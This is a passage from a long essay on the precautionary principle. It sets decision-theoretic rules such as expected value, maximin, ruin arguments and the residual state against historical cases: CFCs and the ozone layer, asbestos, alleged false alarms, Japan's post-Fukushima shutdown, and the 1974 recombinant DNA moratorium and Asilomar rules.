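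For the lake, however, dividing the possibilities differently changes his answer, as it did with the AI safeguards. If each opinion has a one-third chance of being right, treating the lake has an expected value of −9 and doing nothing has −8, so the authorities should do nothing. But the second and third opinions agree that iron acetate makes no difference. If the even split is instead between "it works" and "it makes no difference", treatment has a one in two chance of gaining 12. That chance is worth 6, which is more than the treatment's cost of 5, so the authorities should treat the lake. Hansson uses the term "tuxedo fallacy" for treating real decisions as if their odds were known, as they are in a casino.

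### Fitting the precaution to the evidence

Daniel Steel, a philosopher of science, starts from the Rio Declaration's idea that uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction against serious threats. To turn this into advice, he says, people have to specify what harm counts, how much must be known about it, and what precaution to take. He also requires *consistency*, which means that a rule must not forbid the precaution it recommends, and *efficiency*, which means choosing the least costly of the precautions that pass this test.

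At the dam, the harm might be a flood in the town, the required knowledge might be a scientifically plausible way for it to happen, and the precaution might be draining the reservoir. Suppose an engineer describes a plausible way in which rapid draining could also flood the town. The rule then both recommends draining and forbids it. Steel fixes the safety target first, then requires only as much evidence as the rule needs to be consistent. If measurements indicate that the crack is dangerous, but only a rough argument suggests that draining is, requiring measurements removes the inconsistency. If lowering the water halfway would protect the town just as well for $5 million, efficiency favours that over draining the reservoir for $20 million.

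The method fails if both dangers are equally serious and equally well supported, because any evidence requirement that one meets, the other will meet too. The owner would have to find another precaution, such as draining slowly.

The economist Alan Randall gives a similar rule with a sliding scale. If the evidence for a threat is strong enough and the threat is serious enough, people should use a sufficiently powerful remedy. The required levels of evidence, seriousness and power depend on one another, much as the cost of a precaution and the size of a loss did in the threshold formula. Randall also wants remedies to produce information, and he requires less evidence before using a remedy that is more likely to do so. Lowering the water a little and measuring the crack would protect the town and show whether the pressure was making the crack grow.

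New information is also why irreversible damage deserves extra caution, even from people who are not especially afraid of risk. Suppose that logging a forest would earn $10 million, and that research over the next year will show whether the standing forest is worth nothing or $18 million, with an even chance of each. A government that has to make a final decision today should log, because the forest's average value is only $9 million. Waiting is worth $14 million on average, because the government can then log if the forest proves worthless and keep it otherwise. Economists call the extra $4 million, less any cost of delay, the *quasi-option value* of keeping the choice open.

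Waiting can also have irreversible effects. Chisholm and Clarke point out that greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a century or more, so a government that waits for better climate research loses some choices. Persson (2016), in *What are the core ideas behind the Precautionary Principle?*, similarly recommends extra precaution when acting in time matters at least as much as being right.

### Small risks that add up to ruin

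Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, want a stricter rule for a narrower class of dangers. They distinguish *ruin*, which ends a system, from harm that the system can recover from. A gambler who has lost everything cannot play the next round, and an extinct species cannot return. If exposures are independent, a risk of one in 10,000 per exposure becomes about 10 per cent after 1,000 exposures, 63 per cent after 10,000 and 99 per cent after 46,000. Anyone who accepts the risk once because it is small has the same reason to accept it again. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if the ruin were inevitable.

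The conclusion follows only for decisions that people keep repeating, where each repetition brings a new risk and the risk does not shrink. Keeping nuclear weapons comes close to this, because each year can bring a new crisis or false warning. If the risk stayed at 1 per cent a year, the chance of nuclear war within a century would be 63 per cent. But if governments cut the annual risk by a tenth every year, the total chance of war would stay below 10 per cent however long they kept the weapons. Road accidents happen constantly but don't lead to ruin in this sense, because one death on the road does not spread to everyone else.

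Whether a collider's risk grows with repeated runs depends on how easily its collisions could make a dangerous strangelet. If they could make one easily, the first runs would show it, and later runs would add almost nothing to the risk. Suppose there is a one in 10,000 chance that physicists are wrong to rule this out. The total risk then stays near one in 10,000 however often they run the machine, because the same error would apply to every run. The risk accumulates only if collisions make strangelets very rarely, so that each run adds a new chance of making one.

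Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin lasts forever and is therefore infinitely bad, so no finite benefit can justify any chance of it. As with Weitzman's infinite climate losses, the calculation then cannot rank two options that both carry some chance of ruin. They answer partly by preferring to remove dangerous activities rather than add new interventions, which may have side effects. That is sensible advice about pollution, but it does not help with an asteroid, because deflecting one requires a new intervention.

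Taleb and colleagues apply their precautionary rule mainly to genetically modified crops. They accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for small amounts of nuclear power, because the damage from an accident would be local. Modified plants can spread and cross with wild ones, and by 2014 they made up almost 90 per cent of the maize and 94 per cent of the soybeans grown in the United States. Taleb and colleagues therefore want severe limits on modified crops until their proponents show with near-certainty that they are safe. They reject the argument that the crops might prevent famine, comparing it to urging poor people to play Russian roulette for money.

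A change can be widespread and irreversible without being ruinous, though. A new gene might remain in wild plants forever and do little damage. Taleb and colleagues make a stronger case when they warn about growing one crop over huge areas, since a single disease could then destroy much of the harvest, as in the potato famine of the nineteenth century. But, as they partly acknowledge, conventionally bred crops pose the same danger. To justify treating modified crops as a separate class of risk, they need evidence that the modification makes a global failure much more likely.

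Their argument about doubt is stronger. If climate models are unreliable, warming could be either worse or milder than they predict. When the worst outcomes would do far more harm than the best would do good, greater uncertainty is a reason for more caution, though people who distrust the models often treat it as a reason to do less about emissions.

### Too strong or too weak?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defines a strong precautionary principle as one that requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argues that this principle forbids both regulating and not regulating, because regulation creates possible risks too. For example, a ban on a pesticide may allow malaria to spread, and limits on nuclear power may leave people short of energy.

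Randall replies that this objection assumes both that any risk, however small, triggers the principle and that acting and not acting are usually about equally dangerous. Most versions apply only to serious threats. Sunstein's objection succeeds against a literal reading of the Wingspread text, where any threat of harm triggers the principle. It does not refute versions like Steel's, which include a test for this problem. Sunstein himself has proposed a narrower precautionary principle that applies only to catastrophes.

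He considers weak versions like Rio trivial, because everyone already agrees that people may act without absolute proof. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, also finds it hard to see more than a truism in the Rio text, because no reasonable rule would require full certainty before recommending cost-effective measures against a serious threat.

Steel answers that even the weak version rules out some methods. Cost-benefit analysis needs numerical probabilities, so an agency that waits for them before acting lets uncertainty delay action, which Rio forbids. Not everyone has complied with this rule, since officials and companies in many of the environmental cases in the next section used the lack of proof as a reason to wait. Sandin, Peterson and colleagues, in *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, add that the principle is no vaguer than other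 decision rules and that people can make it more precise through practice. This is a fair defence of the principle as a starting point for legislation, but an official who has only the Rio text still has to decide which threats are serious and which measures are worth their cost.

### A proof of inconsistency

Martin Peterson, a co-author of that defence, later published a proof that precaution conflicts with other requirements of rational choice. His version of the principle applies to a choice between two options that could lead to equally bad catastrophes. People should prefer the option less likely to cause catastrophe, provided the difference in likelihood is large enough and neither catastrophe is negligibly unlikely. He combined this with several conditions, including one that allows people to trade some chance of catastrophe against ordinary benefits.

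Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, shows that even a weak assumption can conflict with the precautionary rule. Suppose that a new power station would raise the chance of a catastrophe from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000, and that this increase is large enough for the rule to apply. The rule then forbids building the station, however cheap its electricity. Anyone who thinks that cheap enough electricity could make even one such station acceptable contradicts the rule.

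Thomas Boyer-Kassem objected to Peterson's proof on the grounds that people may be unable to compare catastrophes with ordinary benefits on one scale. Steel objected that nobody can say, except arbitrarily, what benefit would exactly offset a given increase in catastrophic risk. Stewart's version avoids both objections because it requires only one case in which taking the larger risk is acceptable, not a common scale or an exact balance.

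Defenders of precaution can reply that no such case exists, but that reply makes the rule absolute. Most of them want to allow some trade-offs, and Stefánsson shows that the obvious ways of doing so cause problems. One way is to ignore very small differences in risk. Suppose a government ignores any increase below one in a million, and each of 2,000 successive changes to a policy adds a risk of one in two million and brings a clear benefit. Under this rule, the government should prefer each new version to the one before it. But the last version is riskier than the first by one in 1,000, so the government should also prefer the first to the last, making its preferences circular.

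Another way is to ignore any risk below a fixed level, such as Buffon's one in 10,000. A regulator could then approve ten projects that each carry a risk of one in 50,000, but reject the same ten as a package because their combined risk is about one in 5,000. To avoid this, officials would have to assess together every policy they will ever consider, which is impossible. Hansson had warned that decisions that are each cautious locally may be reckless overall.

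Peterson's proof and the later results show that nobody can keep all of these conditions, but they don't show which one to give up. Stefánsson notes that a supporter of precaution can read the results as a list of the principles of standard decision theory to reject. The results also don't apply when people cannot say which of two catastrophes is more likely.

Stewart explores a way to use both kinds of reasoning in turn. People first list all the probabilities they consider permissible and keep every option that would be best under at least one of them. They then use a cautious rule to choose among the remaining options. At the dying lake, treatment is best if the first opinion has more than a 42 per cent chance of being right. If the permissible estimates run from 20 to 60 per cent, both options survive the first step, and maximin then favours doing nothing. If they run from 50 to 80 per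 cent, only treatment survives, so maximin isn't needed. This method prevents a remote worst case from overriding good evidence, but the result depends on who decides which estimates are permissible.

### Dangers missing from the list

All these rules start from a list of possible outcomes, which may be incomplete. In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, Dominitz and Manski (2026) propose adding one unnamed possibility, the *residual state*, to cover everything the list leaves out, including what nobody has thought of. They also give each possibility a *degree of membership* between 0 and 1, which expresses how far it belongs on the list. In standard decision theory, a possibility is either on the list or off it. Unlike probabilities, degrees of membership need not add up to 1.

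Nobody can say exactly how well a policy would perform in the residual state, so Dominitz and Manski assume only upper and lower limits on the difference in performance between two policies there. They apply this to climate policy, where gradual emissions cuts might look better than rapid ones in the known models but be more exposed to unpleasant surprises.

Suppose, as an invented example, that two climate models each have full membership. Gradual cuts do better than rapid cuts by 3 units in one model and worse by 1 unit in the other. Across the two models, gradual cuts therefore lead by 2 units in total and have the smaller maximum regret. In the residual state, rapid cuts would do better by 5 to 50 units.

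If the residual state has a membership of 0.5, its weighted advantage for rapid cuts is between 2.5 and 25, which is always more than 2, so rapid cuts are better. With a membership of 0.02, the advantage is at most 1, and gradual cuts remain better. With a membership of 0.1, the advantage is between 0.5 and 5, a range that includes 2, so adding up the advantages doesn't show which option is better. Under minimax regret, the government should then choose rapid cuts, because their largest weighted regret is 3, while the largest from gradual cuts is 5, in the residual state.

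Dominitz and Manski tried the same weighting with maximin, but it failed their tests. Multiplying an outcome by a membership of zero gives zero. If every real outcome has a positive value, that zero is the worst value on the list, so a possibility that everyone has ruled out determines the result.

In their model, precaution follows from the assumption that surprises will hurt one policy more than the other. They take this idea from the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin, who argue that if most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of known risks will make options that depend heavily on the unknown look better than they are. The assumption is reasonable when one option keeps conditions close to those people have long experience of, but it is harder to defend when the precaution is itself new. Solar geoengineering, an untested way of cooling the planet, might reduce the known dangers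 of warming but also cause harms nobody has foreseen. The lower limit on its advantage in the residual state would then be negative, and a large enough weight on the unknown could count against using it.

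## What environmental decisions show about acting before proof

Governments have often had to decide about an environmental danger before scientists could prove it was real. In many cases the evidence came later, so people can now check who was right. In the best-known success, governments took their first steps to protect the ozone layer before anyone had observed damage to it.

### A prediction from chemistry

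Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon. In the early 1970s manufacturers put them in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, because they don't burn, are barely toxic and react with almost nothing. In 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Molina and Rowland, in *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes*, worked out where the gases eventually go. Nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys them, so they survive for decades and drift up into the stratosphere, where most of the ozone is. Ultraviolet light there splits them and frees chlorine atoms, which attack the ozone in two steps:

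Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The reaction leaves the chlorine atom unchanged, so one atom may destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules before some other reaction removes it. Ozone absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer, so a large loss of ozone would harm people everywhere.

Nobody had yet observed the ozone loss that CFCs were predicted to cause. Ozone varies with the season, the latitude and the year, so a fall of 1 or 2 per cent would have been undetectable. Testing the prediction on the whole atmosphere would have caused the harm itself. But chemists could check most steps of the argument separately. They measured in the laboratory how fast chlorine attacks ozone. In 1975, balloon measurements showed that CFCs become scarcer with height in the stratosphere, as they should if sunlight destroys them there. A year later, balloon instruments detected chlorine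 monoxide (ClO), which forms when chlorine reacts with ozone.

In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that releasing CFCs at the 1973 rate would eventually destroy about 7 per cent of the ozone layer, with a range of 2 to 20 per cent. In March 1978 the US government banned CFCs as propellants in nearly all spray cans. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, had objected that the theory was unproven but had promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed harm.

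Spray cans accounted for about half of American CFC use. Banning CFCs in them was cheap because manufacturers could switch to pumps, roll-ons or gases such as butane. The ban did not cover refrigerators, which had no ready substitute for CFCs.

### Falling estimates and an unexpected hole

The Academy raised its estimate of the eventual ozone loss to 16.5 per cent in 1979, then cut it to between 5 and 9 per cent in 1982 and to between 2 and 4 per cent in 1984. Most of the changes came from new laboratory measurements of reaction speeds. Each report after 1979 gave officials who followed these figures less reason to act, and the American government took little further action. By the mid-1980s, growth in other uses of CFCs had cancelled most of the reduction from spray cans. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed its members to research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs.

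Two months later, Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey published measurements from Halley Bay in Antarctica. Ozone there in October, the southern spring, had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. No model had predicted this. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software had flagged them as probable errors.

The models had included only reactions between gases and left out those that happen on clouds, a model failure like the one at Castle Bravo. Most chlorine in the stratosphere is normally in compounds that do not attack ozone. But the Antarctic winter is cold enough for thin clouds to form in the stratosphere, and on the surface of the cloud particles these compounds react with one another and release chlorine gas. When the sun returns in spring, its light splits the gas into chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone.

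The 1984 estimate was a global average for the distant future, so it can't be compared directly with ozone loss in one month over one continent. It still greatly understated how much damage CFCs could do and how soon. That is a reason to distrust a low estimate from an incomplete model, but a single case can't show that models usually underestimate harm. The outcome also depended on luck. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. He thought that if industry had chosen bromine compounds instead, there would have been an ozone hole everywhere and in all seasons by the 1970s, before anyone understood the chemistry.

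### Signing before the cause was settled

In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century. They knew that chlorine from CFCs could destroy ozone and that ozone over Antarctica was disappearing, but they did not yet know that CFCs were causing the Antarctic loss. Some scientists thought that rising air was replacing ozone-rich air with ozone-poor air, and others thought that solar activity was producing nitrogen compounds that destroyed ozone.

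Each explanation for the ozone hole predicted something different in the polar air, so researchers could test them against one another. In August and September 1987, a high-flying NASA aircraft repeatedly crossed into the hole from southern Chile. Inside the hole, chlorine monoxide rose to more than 100 times its usual level, and ozone fell where chlorine monoxide rose. The scientists announced their first results after countries had signed the Montreal Protocol.

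The Montreal Protocol required its members to review the evidence at least every four years, and they used the reviews to tighten it. In 1990 they agreed to end production of the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for rich countries. Rowland (1996) reported in *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion by Chlorofluorocarbons (Nobel Lecture)* that some CFCs had already peaked in the atmosphere, though he expected large Antarctic ozone losses until the middle of the twenty-first century. A presentation by the health network CHE (2013) cites a United Nations estimate that action from 1987 onwards prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts.

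Only the first step against CFCs was taken on theory alone, though campaigners sometimes describe the whole response that way. Governments banned CFC propellants in spray cans when they had a partly tested argument and cheap substitutes. They accepted a costly phase-out only after a third of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring and measurements had identified the cause. This roughly matches the threshold formula. But because CFCs last so long, the delay from 1978 to 1987 added to damage that will take most of a century to heal.

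### Asbestos: evidence without action

With asbestos, by contrast, British officials waited for more evidence. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a study of 14 hazards, dates the first clear and credible warning to 1898, when Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, described the sharp, glass-like particles in asbestos dust and the illness of people who breathed it. In 1906 a French inspector reported about 50 deaths at one textile factory. British officials looked at the question again in 1911 and 1917 and found too little evidence for further action.

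In 1930 Edward Merewether, a medical inspector, reported that about a quarter of 363 British asbestos workers had scarred lungs, and that the proportion rose with length of exposure. The rules that followed required factories to control dust, but did not protect the builders and shipyard workers who cut and fitted the finished material. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that men who had worked for 20 years or more in the dustiest jobs had about ten times the usual risk of lung cancer. In 1960 doctors in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a rare cancer of the lining of the lungs, even in people who had only lived near the mines. Britain banned the last type of asbestos in 1999, a century after the factory inspector Lucy Deane reported that asbestos dust harmed workers.

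This danger could be tested, because the victims were already ill and anyone who examined enough of them could measure the risk. Cancers took decades to appear, so for many years a workforce without cancers proved very little, but the scarring was visible much earlier. The European Environment Agency's more general explanation for such delays is that the costs of prevention are usually tangible, immediate and easy to assign to somebody, whereas the costs of doing nothing are spread out and come later.

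The asbestos case therefore does little to support acting on an argument alone. It shows that people can keep demanding more evidence long after the evidence is good enough. Deane's report was not enough to justify banning a useful material in 1898, but it would have justified ventilation and a count of the sick, either of which would have cost little.

The 2001 study is also limited because it includes only missed dangers, cases in which an early warning was right and nobody acted on it. Like famous blunders, these cases can't show how often early warnings are right. The editors had tried to correct this by asking industry representatives for examples of precaution that proved unnecessary, but received none they considered suitable.

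### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the second volume (2013), Hansen and Tickner looked for such cases themselves. They searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and found 88 dangers that somebody had called a false alarm. Most came from four works, whose authors thought governments overreact.

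To count as genuine, a case had to meet two conditions. A regulator must have acted against the suspected danger, and later evidence must have shown with "high confidence", meaning a probability of at least 67 per cent, that the danger was not there. Hansen and Tickner checked each case against reviews by international bodies, then against national reviews, and against individual papers when there was nothing better. Counting the verdicts in their list gives these totals:

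| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The danger was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No regulator acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The dispute was about trading one risk for another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Swine flu |

One of the 28 real dangers is the loss of the ozone layer, which some critics were still calling a false alarm in 1994.

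The four real false alarms, all American, have little in common. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture encouraged farmers to plant extra maize because it expected a fungus, southern corn leaf blight, to ruin the harvest for a second year. The fungus came back but did far less damage, probably because of the weather. In 1977 the government required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, which caused bladder cancer in rats, apparently through a mechanism that humans do not have. Regulators also delayed approving irradiated food for years, although reviews later found it safe to eat.

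The most expensive case was the swine flu campaign of 1976. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of influenza that resembled the 1918 pandemic strain, and one of them died. According to popular theories, serious epidemics returned every 11 years and dangerous strains every 60 or 70, and the new strain fitted both patterns. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the entire population. About 40 million people had been vaccinated when doctors noticed cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. It affected between one in 100,000 and one in 200,000 of those vaccinated, compared with fewer than one in a million others. The government stopped the campaign, and no epidemic occurred.

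Ford's decision to vaccinate looks better when judged by what he knew at the time. The 1957 pandemic had killed about 70,000 Americans and cost $7 billion. Ignoring inflation, and assuming that the vaccine would have prevented the whole loss, spending $135 million was worthwhile if the chance of a similar pandemic was above about 2 per cent. For a milder pandemic like that of 1968, which cost $3.9 billion, the chance would have to be above about 3.5 per cent. Hansen and Tickner also think it is far from obvious, even now, that vaccination was the wrong choice.

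A member of the government's advisory committee suggested a more cautious alternative, which was to make the vaccine and store it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. The committee never properly discussed this in its meeting. A few members talked it over during a break and decided that distribution would take too long, a reasonable worry, since in 1957 the epidemic had spread faster than the vaccine. Two small studies, one of British volunteers and one of monkeys, then suggested that the new strain was mild, but the government went ahead anyway.

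### Why four in 88 is not a rate

Hansen and Tickner's count can't support their conclusion that fear of false alarms is misplaced because such alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed dangers. A false-alarm rate is the share of all precautionary measures that proved unnecessary, and nobody has a list of all such measures. The 88 cases are the ones that critics chose to complain about. Critics probably picked what they considered the clearest examples, which would make false alarms more common on the list than among regulations in general. But they may also have missed many dull ones, because people don't write books about unnecessary rules on obscure chemicals.

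The definition also makes false alarms hard to confirm, because showing that something is harmless takes very large studies. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. Suspected dangers that are not real will therefore tend to stay among the 32 unsettled cases for a long time. If all 32 turned out to be real, false alarms would make up four of the 64 cases in the real, unsettled and false groups, or 6 per cent. If none did, and a regulator had acted in each one, false alarms would make up 36 of the 64, or 56 per cent.

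A study of regulation can reasonably leave out alarms that no regulator acted on, but this hides some of the harm. Health agencies never restricted the MMR vaccine, which protects children against measles, mumps and rubella. Vaccination in Britain still fell after a small 1998 study suggested a link with autism, because parents took their own precautions.

Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently. They also suggest that regulators may already avoid false alarms by acting slowly and demanding a lot of evidence. The second point is the most important qualification for anyone who wants a stricter precautionary rule. A low rate of false alarms among regulators who wait for good evidence is a poor guide to what the rate would be if they acted on much weaker evidence.

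The study found that nearly a third of the dangers on the critics' lists were real. This does refute the simpler claim, which critics had often made, that their lists prove regulators constantly chase imaginary dangers.

### Deaths after a nuclear shutdown

Counting false alarms also misses cases where the danger was real but the precaution did more harm than the danger would have. Japan's closure of its nuclear power stations may be an example. In March 2011 a tsunami caused a meltdown at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and within 14 months every reactor in the country had stopped. Power companies burned imported coal, gas and oil instead, and electricity prices rose.

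*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) examines whether the higher electricity prices killed people by making them heat their homes less. It uses monthly data from 21 large cities between 2007 and 2014. Prices rose by 38 per cent in the Tokyo region but only 14 per cent in Okinawa, which had no nuclear power to replace. Such differences let the researchers check whether cold weather became more deadly where and when electricity became more expensive.

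They found that households used about 3 per cent less electricity for every 10 per cent rise in price, with a delay of a month or two, and that deaths in freezing weather rose with the price. They attributed 320 deaths a year in the 21 cities to the price increases, or 1,280 from 2011 to 2014. The cities contain 28 per cent of Japan's population, so the same effect nationwide would mean more than 4,500 deaths over those four years. They cited a projection of 130 eventual deaths from radiation and a newspaper's count of 1,232 deaths caused by the evacuation, and concluded that the shutdown had contributed to more deaths than the accident.

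That comparison does not show whether the shutdown was a mistake, because it counts deaths from a meltdown that closing the other reactors could not undo. The benefit of closing them was a lower risk of another accident. If another accident would have killed about as many people as the first, roughly 1,360, the shutdown would have had to prevent more than three accidents in four years to offset 4,500 deaths from cold. On those figures, the shutdown looks much more harmful than helpful. But if the worst accident could kill 100,000 people, removing a 4.5 per cent chance of one during those years would offset the deaths from cold. As with Weitzman's climate losses, much depends on how bad the worst case could be. Most of the deaths attributed to the accident also resulted from a precaution, the evacuation.

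The estimate has weaknesses. Applying it to the whole country assumes that people elsewhere heat their homes and respond to prices as people in big cities do, although kerosene and gas stoves are more common in the north. World oil prices were also high in 2012, so the shutdown may not account for the whole price increase. And cold between 0°C and 4°C raised deaths as much per hour as frost did, but Neidell and colleagues found no clear effect of price in that range. On the other hand, they left out deaths from the additional air pollution, and including them would make the shutdown look worse. The abstract of a 2022 revision, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, is more cautious and no longer compares the shutdown with the accident, though the introduction still does.

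*Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) examines another way the shutdown may have led to extra deaths. After the accident, the government asked some regions to cut summer electricity use by up to 15 per cent and told households to set air conditioners no lower than 28°C or use fans instead. He and Tanaka found that these campaigns increased deaths, especially on very hot days. They estimated nearly 7,710 extra deaths a year, about seven times the annual figure implied by the study of prices. They calculated that prices explained only 10 to 30 per cent of the fall in electricity use, and that appeals and social pressure mattered more.

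Both studies found that saving electricity can kill people, but their findings differ on when. The study of prices found little effect in hot weather, perhaps because it did not measure the campaigns. If He and Tanaka are right, much of the harm came from how the government handled the shortage. The government could have kept the reactors closed while telling elderly people to leave the air conditioning on.

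The deaths caused by the electricity price in Japan appear only in statistics, so nobody can name a person who died because of it. The European Environment Agency had observed that the harm from doing nothing is easy to overlook, and in Japan the harm from acting was just as hard to see.

### Questions for an analogy

People who warn of a new danger often compare it with ozone or asbestos, and in AI policy with tobacco and fossil fuels, while their opponents prefer swine flu. A comparison is useful only if the new case resembles the old one in the features that affected the outcome. Four of them did most to make early action on ozone work:

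- *Has anyone tested the mechanism?* By 1978 chemists had checked the main steps from a spray can to a lost ozone molecule. The fear of swine flu relied heavily on supposed cycles in past epidemics, which nobody could check before the next winter.
- *Would there be measurable signs before the worst harm?* The Antarctic hole appeared while the ozone over most of the world was still largely intact, and it persuaded governments that the theory had not. Scarred lungs gave a similar warning about asbestos, which governments mostly wasted.
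- *Are there substitutes?* Butane could replace CFCs in spray cans at little cost. Japan's substitutes for nuclear power were expensive fuel and colder or hotter homes. When a complete substitute is missing, a partial measure may do. Nitrites in bacon can form substances that cause cancer, but they also prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning. In 1978 American regulators therefore kept nitrites, reduced the permitted amount and required an additive that blocks the harmful reaction.
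- *Can people revise the measure?* Members of the Montreal Protocol tightened it as evidence arrived, and the American government removed the label from saccharin. Nobody could take back a vaccine after the injection, which was a good reason to consider storing it first.

The list comes from one success and a handful of other cases, so it can't be used to estimate how likely a new danger is, but it can show which actions a comparison supports. For example, some people feared that the RHIC collider would make a dangerous strangelet. No experiment had confirmed any step of the mechanism, so the danger was much less credible in 1999 than ozone loss was in 1978. But postponing the collider would have been cheap and easy to reverse, as the ban on spray-can propellants was. The comparison therefore gives some support for delaying the collider but none for banning it permanently.

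The lack of early signs makes the danger harder to believe in, because nothing like the Antarctic ozone hole can confirm the theory, but it also removes the best argument for waiting. Governments could postpone the expensive part of their response to CFCs because the damage arrived gradually and they could still limit it after 1985. If a strangelet had started to consume the Earth, any response would have come too late.

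## Pausing research to gather evidence on recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria

When any response would come too late, people can still delay taking the risk and look for evidence in the meantime. The economics paper *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced the idea of quasi-option value, which is what the government in an earlier example gained by putting off logging its forest.

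The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, names three conditions for such a gain: uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more. If biologists or AI developers pause their work and nobody learns anything in the meantime, they will face the same decision later with the same evidence.

### What a test is worth

Suppose that a project would gain 10 if it is safe and lose 1,000 if it is dangerous, and that the chance of danger is 10 per cent. Going ahead at once is worth

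0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −91

Never going ahead is worth 0, which is better. Now suppose that a test costs 2, always detects the danger and never gives a false alarm. The developer can test first and go ahead only after a clean result:

0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7

Testing first is now the best option, and false alarms would make little difference. If the test also wrongly flagged one safe project in ten as dangerous, testing would still be worth 6.1.

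Missed dangers matter far more. If the test misses one danger in five, testing first and trusting the result is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 1,000 − 2 = −13

A clean result from this test lowers the chance of danger from 10 per cent to about 2.2 per cent, but the project is worthwhile only if the chance is below about 1 per cent. The developer should therefore abandon the project whatever the test finds, and should not pay for the test. The test would be worth its price only if it missed fewer than 7 per cent of dangers.

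A second test of the same quality could make the project worthwhile. If the two tests miss dangers independently, both will miss only one danger in 25, and running the second after a clean first result makes the whole plan worth about 1.2. If they miss the same dangers, the second test uses resources without catching anything more.

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone goes ahead. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this "independent learning". But sometimes people can learn about a danger only by trying the thing they are worried about. They then learn nothing by waiting, and they need a trial small enough to contain.

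Suppose that such a trial costs 2 and always reveals the danger, but that a real danger has a 1 per cent chance of escaping and causing the full loss. The expected loss from an escape is 0.1 × 0.01 × 1,000, or 1, so the plan is still worth 6. If the chance of escape were 10 per cent, the plan would be worth −3.

### The moratorium of 1974

Biologists faced this problem in the early 1970s, when they learned to cut genes out of one species and join them to the DNA of another. They put this recombinant DNA into bacteria, which copied it whenever they divided. They usually used *E. coli*, some strains of which live in the human gut.

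In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. The microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned him to object. Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition" (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). SV40 had already reached many people through contaminated polio vaccine, so it was not absurd to worry about a tumour virus spreading from a laboratory.

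*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, July 1974) asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself independently, such as the small loops of DNA that bacteria exchange. The 11 signatories admitted they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up a committee to oversee experiments on the hazards, and called for an international meeting.

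Many scientists protested the moratorium, but everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The moratorium could not settle much by itself because, as Fredrickson points out, it forbade the experiments that would eventually have to supply the answers.

### Asilomar's graded rules

About 150 people from 15 countries met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed to end the pause and match the precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) described four levels of containment. At the lowest, researchers wore laboratory coats and did not eat, drink or smoke at work. At the highest, they worked behind air locks, showered on leaving and filtered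 or burned the exhaust air.

The participants also wanted biological containment, which meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They thought this could make the experiments safer by "many orders of magnitude", but researchers had to test the weakened strains rigorously before relying on them. The participants still ruled out a few experiments, including those with genes for toxins or DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

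In terms of the two-stage example, containment reduced the chance that a trial would release the danger it was meant to reveal, though nobody knew by how much. Berg and his co-authors called the first risk estimates "difficult and intuitive" and listed open questions, such as how long laboratory bacteria survive outdoors and whether foreign DNA helps or hinders them. They proposed starting with strict protection and changing it as knowledge improved.

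The vote to resume work was overwhelming, but four or five people opposed the final statement. They included James Watson and Stanley Cohen, who had both signed the 1974 letter. Cohen complained that he could not support a text without seeing its wording.

### How the rules relaxed

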